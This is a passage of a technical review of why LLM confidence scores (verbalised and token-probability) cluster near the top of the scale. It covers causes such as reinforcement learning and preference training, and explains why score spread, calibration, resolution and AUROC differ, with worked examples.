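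*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. More than 98% of its scores were exactly 100. The four models in this part of the study got between 29% and 49% of the questions right, so at least half of Gemma's answers were wrong. Kumaran left Gemma's confidence scores out of several analyses because they hardly varied.

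Other models spread their scores more widely. On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used a broad range of scores and tended to score its correct answers higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores formed two groups, one near 25% and the other between 80% and 100%. A random guess on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being correct, so the lower scores may come from questions on which the model had little basis for choosing an answer.

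### More recent models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested two models newer than those above, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model was given 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, three times each. The models used software tools to search a folder of documents, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

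When the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100. The scores averaged 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right, so the scores were about 16 points too high on average. Fable 5 put 97 of its 123 answers to the same questions in that band, where the scores averaged 94.5 and 94.8% of the answers were right. It scored another 20 answers in the eighties, and 65% of those were right.

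Sánchez also added irrelevant documents to the folder, which made the answers harder to find. GPT-5.6 Sol still placed 118 of its 123 scores in the top band, where its accuracy was 81.4%. Fable 5 placed 81 of its 118 scores in that band, where its accuracy was 88.9%.

These accuracies are probably a little low because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers with dates or amounts in an unexpected format. The 123 answers come from only 41 questions, and the ten-point bands are too wide to show whether the scores clustered at a few exact values. The results do show that saturation continued in at least one leading model of 2026, but they concern question answering, not classification, and the study didn't include GPT-6.

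In a separate quiz in the same paper, models read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost identical average confidence (97.9 and 97.8), but their accuracies were 97.1% and 84.3%.

### Seven small models and a validity screen

The most detailed test of saturation in small models is in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). Seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, each answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence as a percentage. Cacioli registered the predictions and the analysis before collecting the data, so the thresholds could not be chosen to fit the results. One prediction was that, averaged over the models, more than 60% of the scores would be at least 95%. On average, 91.7% of the scores were that high, and the share for individual models ranged from 72.4%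 to 96.8%.

The study then asked whether the scores were usable at all. Psychologists check a completed personality questionnaire for signs of careless or uniform answering before they interpret it, and Cacioli adapted this practice to confidence scores. The screen works as follows:

1. Call every score of at least 0.50 "high" and every other score "low", and count the right and wrong answers in each group.
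2. Reject the scores as invalid if they have fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of them fall in one group.
3. If any of the four counts is below five, stop and record that the data are insufficient.
4. Reject the scores if at least half of the right answers have low scores.
5. Reject them if at least 95% of the wrong answers have high scores.
6. Reject them if low scores are clearly more common among right answers than among wrong ones, by more than 5 percentage points.

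Steps 4 to 6 also require a confidence interval that supports the rejection. If the interval is too wide, the result is "indeterminate".

All seven models failed at step 2. Five of them gave high scores to between 94.9% and 98.6% of their wrong answers. The other two, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never gave a score below 50%. Both models' scores must have varied somewhere above 50%, because a constant score has an AUROC of 0.5 and the lowest AUROC among the seven models was 0.527. Cacioli's description of their output as a constant is therefore too strong.

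The cut at 0.50 makes sense for trivia, where a model with no idea of the answer should give a score near 0, but not for a task with two labels, where scores rarely go below 0.5. Classifier B is perfectly calibrated, with accuracy of 95%, 80%, 65% and 50% at scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, but the screen would reject it because every score counts as high. The screen needs a higher cut for two-label classifiers.

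#### Why AUROC stayed above 0.5

The seven models' AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which may seem too high for scores that the screen rejected. The reason is that AUROC can rise above 0.5 even if only a few scores lie outside the pile, provided that they belong mostly to wrong answers. When there are just two score levels, one for the pile and one below it, the formula is simple:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers below the pile − share of right answers below the pile) ÷ 2

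Suppose a model gets 360 of 500 questions right and 140 wrong. It gives a lower score to 35 of the wrong answers (25%) and 18 of the right ones (5%), and the same high score to everything else. The AUROC is 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.60, although 447 of the 500 scores (89%) are identical. Those 447 answers include 105 of the 140 errors, which the score can't distinguish from the right answers.

Cacioli attributes the AUROCs to the small share of scores below 95%. Differences among the scores of 95% and above may also have contributed, because AUROC treats 95% and 100% as different scores even though both count towards the 91.7%.

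#### The ten-category prompt

Cacioli also tested whether words would work better than percentages. A second prompt told the model to classify its confidence into one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning or explanation. Cacioli predicted that at least two models would no longer fail the screen. None passed. Six had too little usable data, and Gemma 2 9B was again invalid.

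The prompt had disrupted the task itself. Five models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly with the percentage prompt now got between 0.2% and 4.2% right. The paper's abstract says six models, but its table shows five. The reasoning model in the group, a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, gave a usable reply to only 13.5% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B kept an accuracy of 65.2%, but that figure counts only the 30.7% of its replies that a program could read.

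The wording of the instruction is a likely explanation. As quoted in the paper, it refers to "the answer above", but it comes before the question and never asks for an answer, so some models may have named a category without answering. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about verbal categories in general, and Cacioli leaves open whether a simpler set would work.

#### What varied with the scores

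Even these crowded scores contained some information about difficulty. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' confidence on each question, the average had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. The paper takes this as evidence that the models hold information that is lost when they write a number. But the average is computed from the written numbers, so they must retain some of that information.

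The link to token probabilities was much weaker. A regression that predicted each verbalised score from the token probabilities of the answer explained a median of 6% of the variance, though the scores varied so little that any predictor would have had little to explain. In the DeepSeek-trained model, longer reasoning went with lower confidence (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty). Reasoning may affect the score, or hard questions may simply lead to both longer reasoning and lower confidence.

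The study used one short prompt asking for a percentage, ran compressed versions of the models, and chose tokens without randomness. A different prompt might produce more varied scores from the same models.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities can cluster even closer to 1 than verbalised scores do. In Circo's test, 87% of the token probabilities were above 0.9, compared with 48% of the verbalised scores for the same labels. The token probabilities averaged 0.99, but only 92% of the labels were correct.

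Sun and colleagues found that 65% to 94% of token-probability scores from Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini were above 0.99. When the models wrote out their confidence instead, they labelled 83% to 93% of the items correctly. If accuracy was similar in the token-probability runs, then in the runs with the largest share of scores above 0.99, many of the wrong labels must have had scores that high too.

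Verbalised scores pile up because thousands of items share exactly the same number, whereas token probabilities are nearly all different but very close to 1. The top-five share therefore misses the pile-up in token probabilities, but the share of scores above a fixed level, such as 0.99, detects it. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B's token probabilities have a top-five share of 0% but an ECE of 0.283, which is worse than the 0.235 of its verbalised scores.

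### A pile at 0.80

Confidence scores can also cluster away from the top of the scale. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) studied 1,946 conference calls in which managers of large American companies answered questions from financial analysts. Seven low-cost LLMs, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, rated the answers on measures such as sentiment, clarity and exposure to climate risk, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each rating.

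About 30% of the confidence scores were exactly 0.80, and more than 80% were between 0.70 and 0.95. Each model's median was between 0.80 and 0.90. These aren't strictly classification scores, because each one expresses confidence in a numerical rating rather than a label. The ratings also have no answer key.

Boustanifar and Mansouri instead checked whether models agreed more when they were confident. The rank correlation between two models' ratings averaged 0.52 over all calls, 0.48 when both models' confidence was at or above their own median for that measure, and 0.33 when both were in their top quarter. Only six of the thirteen measures had enough variation for the last figure. High confidence therefore didn't identify the ratings on which models agreed. Part of the drop may come from the selection itself, since correlations tend to shrink when ratings vary less. On climate and political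 risk, for example, the models were most confident about calls they rated zero.

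## Why do the scores pile up near the top?

The simplest cause is an easy task. This is harmless, because most labels are right and so most scores should be high. Other causes raise the scores whether or not the labels are right, and these causes differ between token probabilities and verbalised confidence.

### Easy items

The accuracy of the top-scored items shows how much of a pile an easy task can explain. If 900 labels have a score of 0.99 and the scores are calibrated, about nine should be wrong. Classifier A gave 900 items a score of 1.0, which implies no errors, but 160 of those labels were wrong, so an easy task can't explain that pile.

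High scores that pile up are often partly justified. In Circo's test on hospital reports, the 434 token probabilities above 0.9 averaged 0.99, so about four of those labels should have been wrong, but about 35 were. Most of the labels were correct, so a high score was justified, but the roughly 30 extra errors need another explanation. The gap is clearer for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on only 79% of the answers it scored 100. Dai and Wang take such gaps as a sign that the most common number is a default output.

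### From logits to probabilities

Before a model has probabilities, it has a raw number for each token, called a logit. A function called the softmax converts the logits. Over the permitted labels, it works like this:

probability of a label = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all labels

With two labels, only the gap between their logits matters:

probability of the chosen label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

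| Gap between the logits | Probability of the chosen label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

Increasing the gap from 0 to 5 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.993, but increasing it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007. Every gap above 4.6 gives a score above 0.99. Two items with gaps of 5 and 10 therefore fall in the same bar of almost any histogram, even though one gap is twice the other.

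The softmax gives large gaps similar scores, but something else makes the gaps large. A gap of 5 is perfectly calibrated if 993 in 1,000 labels with that gap are right, so the overconfidence has to come from whatever made the gaps too wide.

### Training past the right answer

Fine-tuning a model on reviews with known labels reduces a loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the known label. When the gap in favour of that label is 5, the loss is 0.0067, and when it is 10, the loss is 0.00005. The model chooses the right label in both cases, but a wider gap still lowers the loss, so further training keeps widening it. If the model gets every training example right, no finite gap minimises the loss.

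Wide gaps increase the loss on new reviews. Suppose the model gets 90% of them right and has the same gap on all of them. The average loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90, equal to the accuracy. At a gap of 5, the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.51 because each wrong label has a loss of 5.0. A developer can avoid most of this increase by checking the loss on held-out examples and stopping training when it starts to rise.

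There is little sign that this mechanism produces the piles in current LLMs. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on examples of their test tasks, and its ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.013 on BoolQ and from 0.132 to 0.022 on AG News, a set of news articles to sort into four topics. Ordinary fine-tuning thus improved calibration, although longer training on a small data set might still worsen it.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, also seems to produce good calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason. If a model were 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss. Training should find an improvement that simple, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

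They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence, a form of sampling agreement. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and the smallest were calibrated about as well as the largest.

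### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with rewards or with people's preferences. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Suppose that "negative" is the right label for 70% of a certain kind of lukewarm review, and that a right label earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model writes "negative" with probability p, its expected reward is:

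0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

The expected reward grows as p rises to 1, whereas the pretraining loss would be lowest at p = 0.7. Reward training therefore pushes the model towards certainty on reviews where a calibrated score would be 0.7.

Xie and colleagues call this effect sharpening. They make a similar argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The DPO loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but it has no term that makes either probability match how often a reply is right.

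Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: one that was only pretrained, one fine-tuned on example replies, and one that then also went through DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Because the models share a starting point, this is good evidence about what caused the miscalibration, but the researchers tested only one model family and measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers instead of label probabilities.

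Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, and the figures are averages over seven tasks:

| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made the confidence less reliable, but the ECE fell under both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and the overconfident scores without changing the scores. That explanation fits GRPO well, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 2.8, but it accounts for only about two-thirds of the fall under DPO. The released model had already been trained with GRPO. The experiment is therefore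 better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can undo overconfidence than that reinforcement learning caused it.

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues found that the released Qwen3 4B model's scores were sharpened towards 0 and 1. They asked the model whether each of its own trivia answers was correct and took the normalised probability of "Yes" as the score. About 69% of the scores were 0.9 or higher, although only 54% of the answers were right. Another 25% were below 0.1, and less than 6% fell in between. After supervised fine-tuning, 82% of the scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

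Sharpening isn't inevitable. GLM4 9B, used as released, had an average ECE of 0.041 on the paper's four classification tasks, compared with 0.165 for Qwen3 4B. If GLM4's training also ended with reinforcement learning, as Xie and colleagues say is true of nearly all modern LLMs, the details of that training must matter a lot.

### Labels written after reasoning

When a model reasons before it writes a label, the label's token probability depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the reviewer clearly disliked the film", "negative" is almost the only plausible next word, and its probability will be close to 1 even if the model misread the review.

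Most of the uncertainty then comes from which line of reasoning the model happens to produce. Suppose seven in ten attempts at a review lead to "negative" and three in ten to "positive", and the model always gives the label it has reasoned towards a probability of 0.99. The chance that the model answers "negative" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. Yet every reply, including the "positive" ones, has a score of 0.99.

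This follows from how models generate text, and Nakkiran and colleagues' results are consistent with it but don't test it directly. When their pretrained models reasoned through mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often won by a small margin, so sampling agreement was too low for the models' accuracy. Repeated attempts showed the variation between lines of reasoning, which the label's probability in a single reply would hide. Models with further training were also underconfident on the easier of two mathematics sets, but overconfident on the harder one. The effect of reasoning thus depends on the kind of score, and label probabilities that pile up near 1.0 after reasoning don't necessarily mean that repeated answers would agree.

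### Favourite numbers

To verbalise its confidence, a model also has to choose digits. Round numbers are common in the text that models learn from, so a model may give "95" a high probability almost regardless of the item. Dai and Wang tested this by asking for confidence on scales whose upper ends are not multiples of five, such as 0 to 73 or 14 to 86. The models still preferred round numbers.

They also replaced the usual scale with one that ran from 60 to 100. A model that is 95% sure should write 98 on that scale, and one that is 50% sure should write 80. The models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. This would be expected if models tend to produce certain numbers whatever the scale.

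The way a model picks its digits can also hide differences. At a temperature of zero, which Dai and Wang used, the model always writes its most probable token. Suppose it assigns 50% to "95", 30% to "85" and 20% to "70" for one review, and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. The probability-weighted average scores are 87 and 84.5, but the model writes 95 for both reviews.

The tendency of models to give round numbers explains why there are few distinct scores, but not why the scores are high, since 20 and 50 are round too.

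### Agreeing with the claim on offer

When a model rates its confidence in an answer, simply having the answer in its input may raise the score. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model with little information about a man called Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two scores should add up to at most 100%, because the claims can't both be true.

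The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions. Qwen3 8B produced ten candidate answers to each question, then judged each candidate separately, with the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. After discounting candidates that meant the same thing, the researchers added up the confidence for each question. The total was often above 1, and it was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. This is what we would expect if a model accepts claims most readily where it has little information.

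Some results are evidence against this explanation. For many questions the model got wrong, the total was near 0, so it had in effect rejected every candidate. The total was also above 1 for many questions it got right. Suggestibility seems to raise some scores a lot and others hardly at all.

Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. Mere exposure to a claim can't explain that difference, because the claim was in the prompt both times.

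### Following the answer but not its truth

A confidence score should change when the answer changes, but Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) found in *ADVICE* that it often hardly does. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, put each answer before the confidence request, and recorded the probability of every possible score. For most pairs of answers to the same question, these probabilities were nearly identical. The models also paid less attention to the answer than to the question when they produced the score.

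Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence and regard it as a main cause of overconfidence. The comparison probably overstates answer-independence, because two wrong answers to the same question deserve similar scores, so many pairs should be close even for a well-calibrated model. The pile could also just as easily cause the independence as result from it, since a model that writes "95" for almost everything for some other reason will also give scores that don't depend on the answer.

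Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found that the answer can matter a lot, but in an unhelpful way. They took questions that Qwen2.5 3B had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the answer in the prompt. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had said "architect". The replacements were the true answer ("politician"), another wording of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an irrelevant phrase ("board game"). For each, they measured how far the logits for high scores exceeded those for low ones, and how much that difference fell from the original answer:

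| Replacement answer | Average fall |
|---|---|
| True answer | 8.50 |
| True answer, reworded | 8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 7.71 |
| Irrelevant phrase | 8.68 |

The true answer lowered the model's confidence about as much as "board game" did. In these cases the score reflected whether the model had produced the answer itself, which fits the comparison with users' answers above. But Zhao and colleagues chose these questions because the true answer sharply lowered confidence. They set aside others where it raised confidence, so the result doesn't show that the scores never depend on whether the answer is true.

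*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, to find out whether it works out its confidence when asked for it or earlier, while processing the answer.

The evidence favoured the earlier point. Copying the activations at the line break after the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the model from attending to that line break as it wrote its score changed about 21% of the scores. Preventing it from attending directly to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. The activations at the line break in turn depended on the answer's tokens.

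Gemma 3's confidence depended on its answer and was somewhat useful, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The model used both ends of the scale, though it favoured the upper end. A score that the model computes from its answer therefore doesn't have to pile up near the top.

### Rewards for confident wording

Preference training could raise verbalised scores more directly. If the people or programs that judge replies rate firm ones above hedged ones, training will favour firm wording, and "95%" is firmer than "60%". Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that preference training made verbalised overconfidence worse, but they tested no models from before preference training themselves.

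*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) allows a rough comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Average confidence on four question sets was 45% to 52% for the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 60% to 67% for that of Qwen2.5 7B. The instruction-tuned versions of both averaged about 88%. Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version averaged only 63%, much the same as its pretrained version on some sets. The pretrained figures are not very stable. One table gives Llama 49% on MMLU and another gives 19%, though both are far below 88%. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other steps of instruction tuning, or show that a preference for firm wording raised the scores.

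Training may also inflate scores if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, because the model then loses nothing by reporting full confidence every time. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes a training method that adds a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence score and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.30 at a score of 1.0 and falls to its minimum, 0.21, at a score of 0.7. With this penalty, the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right.

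### Does the model lack the information?

A pile of high scores could mean either that nothing inside the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, or that something does but the confidence score doesn't reflect it.

Miao and Ungar argue for the second explanation. They fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often Qwen2.5 7B would solve each question in 50 attempts. Its predictions correlated with the actual success rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two sets of weights were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means exactly at right angles and 1 means identical directions.

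They then used the first probe to correct the second signal. For each mathematics problem, they shifted the activations so that the stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B.

The probe result calls for caution because the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. The probe therefore estimated how hard a question was for the model and couldn't detect whether a particular answer was wrong. It was also trained on questions with known answers, and a trained probe can find signals that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from activations at several positions where altering those activations didn't change the stated confidence.

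Miao and Ungar also report a worse mismatch when the prompt asked for a solution as well as a score. The directions for confidence and accuracy went from weakly aligned (a cosine similarity of up to 0.26) to opposed (as low as −0.63). Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning, but the prompt asked for the score first, and the activations again came from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned. The request for two tasks at once is a more likely cause.

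Zhao and colleagues found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that pushed the scores up. Weakening their effect lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.2 3B on one question set from 0.570 to 0.020. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from scores to accuracy and keeps the scores in the same order, lowered it to 0.008. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering all the scores, so better calibration alone doesn't prove that a method has released hidden information.

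Gains in AUROC are more convincing, because just lowering all the scores wouldn't produce them. Seo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, using only trivia questions, to give high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.770 on trivia and from 0.508 to 0.692 on MMLU, which it hadn't trained on. Just telling the model to consider its answer raised the MMLU figure to 0.528. A rival method that trains the scores with a Brier penalty, without contrasting answers to the same question, did better still on Gemma 2 9B. The gains show that these models can put far more information into the score than they do by default, but they don't establish that the original fault was confidence that didn't depend on the answer.

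*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also reports that the entropy of a model's token probabilities, from a single reply, separates right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence does. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found only a small difference, with an AUROC of 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer and 0.71 for the stated confidence. The two signals still differed, since log-probabilities explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained 38%.

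Small models in particular thus seem to have information that is missing from their written scores, but that information is limited. Even after the supervised fine-tuning that gave Xie and colleagues their best results, Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.842 on AG News, so a wrong label still scored higher than a right one in roughly one pair in six.

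## Does a wider spread make the scores more informative?

The mathematical argument for treating spread as a goal in itself assumes that the scores are calibrated, and saturated scores usually aren't. Spread can still look worth pursuing for its own sake because it sometimes increases as the scores improve. For example, supervised fine-tuning made Qwen3 4B's scores both more varied and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

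### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, credits Murphy with splitting the Brier score into three parts in his 1973 work on weather forecasts.

The split starts with the items at a single score level. Write c for their score and a for the accuracy of their labels. A right label adds (1 − c)² and a wrong one adds c², so the average at that level is:

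a × (1 − c)² + (1 − a) × c² = (c − a)² + a × (1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between score and accuracy. The second is the error that would remain even if the score equalled the accuracy, because right and wrong labels would still share the same score.

The next step is to average over all the levels, weighting each by its number of items. With A for the overall accuracy, the average of a × (1 − a) equals A × (1 − A) minus the variance of a across the levels. This gives:

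Brier score = average of (c − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A × (1 − A)

or, in words:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is a squared counterpart of the ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between score levels, so it is high when labels are nearly all right at some scores and often wrong at others. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.16 for a classifier that is right 80% of the time. If that classifier gave every label a score of 0.80, its calibration error and resolution would both be 0 and its Brier score would be 0.16, which is higher than any useful set of scores should have.

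### When variance equals resolution

If the scores are perfectly calibrated, a equals c at every level and the mean score equals the overall accuracy, A. The average of (a − A)² is then the variance of the scores. Yang and colleagues base their use of variance on this equality.

Classifier B meets the condition, so its variance and its resolution are both 0.0225. A third classifier, C, is not calibrated. It labels the same 1,000 items, also gets 800 right, and has the same histogram as B, but it assigns its scores to the items at random. Its labels are therefore 80% right at every score level, including 320 of the 400 with a score of 0.95 and 80 of the 100 with a score of 0.5.

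| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance | 0.0009 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Calibration error | 0.0374 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0.0044 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.193 | 0.1375 | 0.1825 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

No measure of spread can distinguish B from C, because their histograms are identical. Yet B's scores help an operator find errors, and C's are no help. C's Brier score is 0.0225 worse than the 0.16 that a constant score of 0.80 would get, and that difference equals the variance of C's scores.

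Variance can also understate the information in a set of scores. A's labels are 82% accurate when scored 1.0 and 60% accurate when scored 0.9, a gap of 22 percentage points for a score difference of only 0.1. This makes A's resolution about five times its variance. A therefore ranks its answers slightly better than C does, with a twenty-fifth of the variance. A still has the worst Brier score of the three because it is so overconfident.

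A different way of writing the Brier score shows what spread costs:

Brier score = score variance + uncertainty − 2 × covariance + (mean score − accuracy)²

The covariance between the score and correctness is positive when right labels tend to have higher scores. If the mean score stays the same, widening the spread improves the Brier score only if the covariance rises by more than half as much as the variance. The covariance is 0.0225 for B and 0 for C.

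Concentrated scores can be very informative, depending on which items fall outside the pile. Suppose all 100 of A's 0.9 scores had been on wrong labels. The histogram would be unchanged, with 90% of the scores at 1.0, but the resolution would be 0.071, more than three times B's, and the AUROC would be 0.75, about the same as B's.

Resolution has a limitation too, since it doesn't depend on the direction of the difference. Pohle gives the example of a forecaster who knows the size of a coming change but always gets its sign wrong. This forecaster has the same resolution as one who gets everything right, and the mistake appears only as a large calibration error. A classifier that gave higher scores to its errors than to its correct answers could also have high resolution, but its AUROC would be below 0.5, so resolution is best read alongside AUROC.

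### Stretching the scores

Stretching the scale increases the variance without adding any information. If an analyst multiplies each score's distance from 1.0 by five, A's scores of 0.9 become 0.5 and its scores of 1.0 don't change. The variance rises from 0.0009 to 0.0225, the same as for B and C.

The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.56. The same items still share a score, so the resolution is still 0.0044. The Brier score improves slightly, from 0.193 to 0.185, but only because 0.5 is closer than 0.9 to the 60% accuracy of those labels. Three sets of scores now have a variance of 0.0225, but their resolutions are 0.0225, 0.0044 and 0.

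Stretching the scores can help with calibration. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, note that an order-preserving mapping can correct miscalibration after the fact, but can't supply a missing ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### A ceiling on the variance

The average of a × (1 − a) can't be negative, so resolution can never exceed uncertainty. For calibrated scores, resolution equals variance, which gives a ceiling:

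variance of calibrated scores ≤ accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Scores reach this ceiling only if every right label has a score of 1 and every wrong label has a score of 0. Without scores below 0.5, which are rare on two-label tasks, the ceiling is lower still:

| Accuracy | Highest variance if calibrated | Highest variance if no score is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
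| 98% | 0.0196 | 0.0096 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0049 |

A classifier that is 98% accurate therefore can't have as much variance as B (0.0225) and remain calibrated. Calibration requires a mean score of 0.98, so the scores fall short of 1.0 by an average of 0.02. If more than a fifth of the scores were 0.9 or lower, the average shortfall would be more than 0.02, so at least 80% of them must be above 0.9.

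The ceiling limits how far apart the scores can be, but not how many distinct values they can take. The 98% classifier could give 1,000 items 1,000 different scores and still be calibrated, as long as most were close to 1.0.

Because of the ceiling, comparing the variances of two classifiers with different accuracies can make the better one look worse. Pohle suggests dividing resolution by uncertainty, which gives the share of the variation in correctness that the scores account for, like the R² of a regression. This share is 2.8% for A, 14% for B and 0% for C.

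### Sharpness subject to calibration

A well-known principle about spread in forecasting research is to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, where each forecast gives a range of likely values for a quantity such as wind speed. A sharp forecast has a narrow range.

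In one of their simulations, an ideal forecaster uses everything known about the current situation, and a second forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. Both forecasters' 90% ranges contain the outcome about 90% of the time, but the ideal forecaster's ranges average 3.29 units wide and the second forecaster's average 4.65. The second forecaster passes this check without being very useful, as does a classifier that always gives its overall accuracy as its score.

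Gneiting and colleagues define sharpness as the "concentration" of the forecasts, which can mislead readers who are used to thinking about histograms of confidence scores. They mean that each single forecast is narrow, not that many forecasts are alike. For a label that is either right or wrong, the width of a single forecast can be measured by c × (1 − c), which is largest at a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 at scores of 0 and 1. Over a set of scores with mean m:

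average of c × (1 − c) = m × (1 − m) − score variance

For calibrated scores, m must equal the accuracy, so making the individual forecasts narrower is the same as increasing the variance. In that case, the principle favours a wider spread.

Without calibration, the mean score can take any value, and sharper scores need not have a larger variance. The average of c × (1 − c) is 0.009 for A and 0.1375 for B, so A's scores are much sharper than B's, although their variance is far smaller. The principle requires calibration because an overconfident classifier can produce arbitrarily sharp scores.

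*Calibration Is Not Enough* shows how badly sharp scores can do. In this simulation, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, gave each question a random difficulty between 0 and 1, and the chance of a right answer was 1 minus the difficulty. They then compared several ways of assigning scores. The variances below follow from the set-up:

| Score | Variance | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
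|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 − difficulty | 0.083 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0 or 1 at random, with 1 more likely on easy questions | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The third set has the highest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1, and the worst Brier score. Its scores depend partly on difficulty, so they rank answers better than a constant score does. But their resolution is only 0.028, about a ninth of their variance. The scores with a moderate spread had the best Brier score and AUROC.

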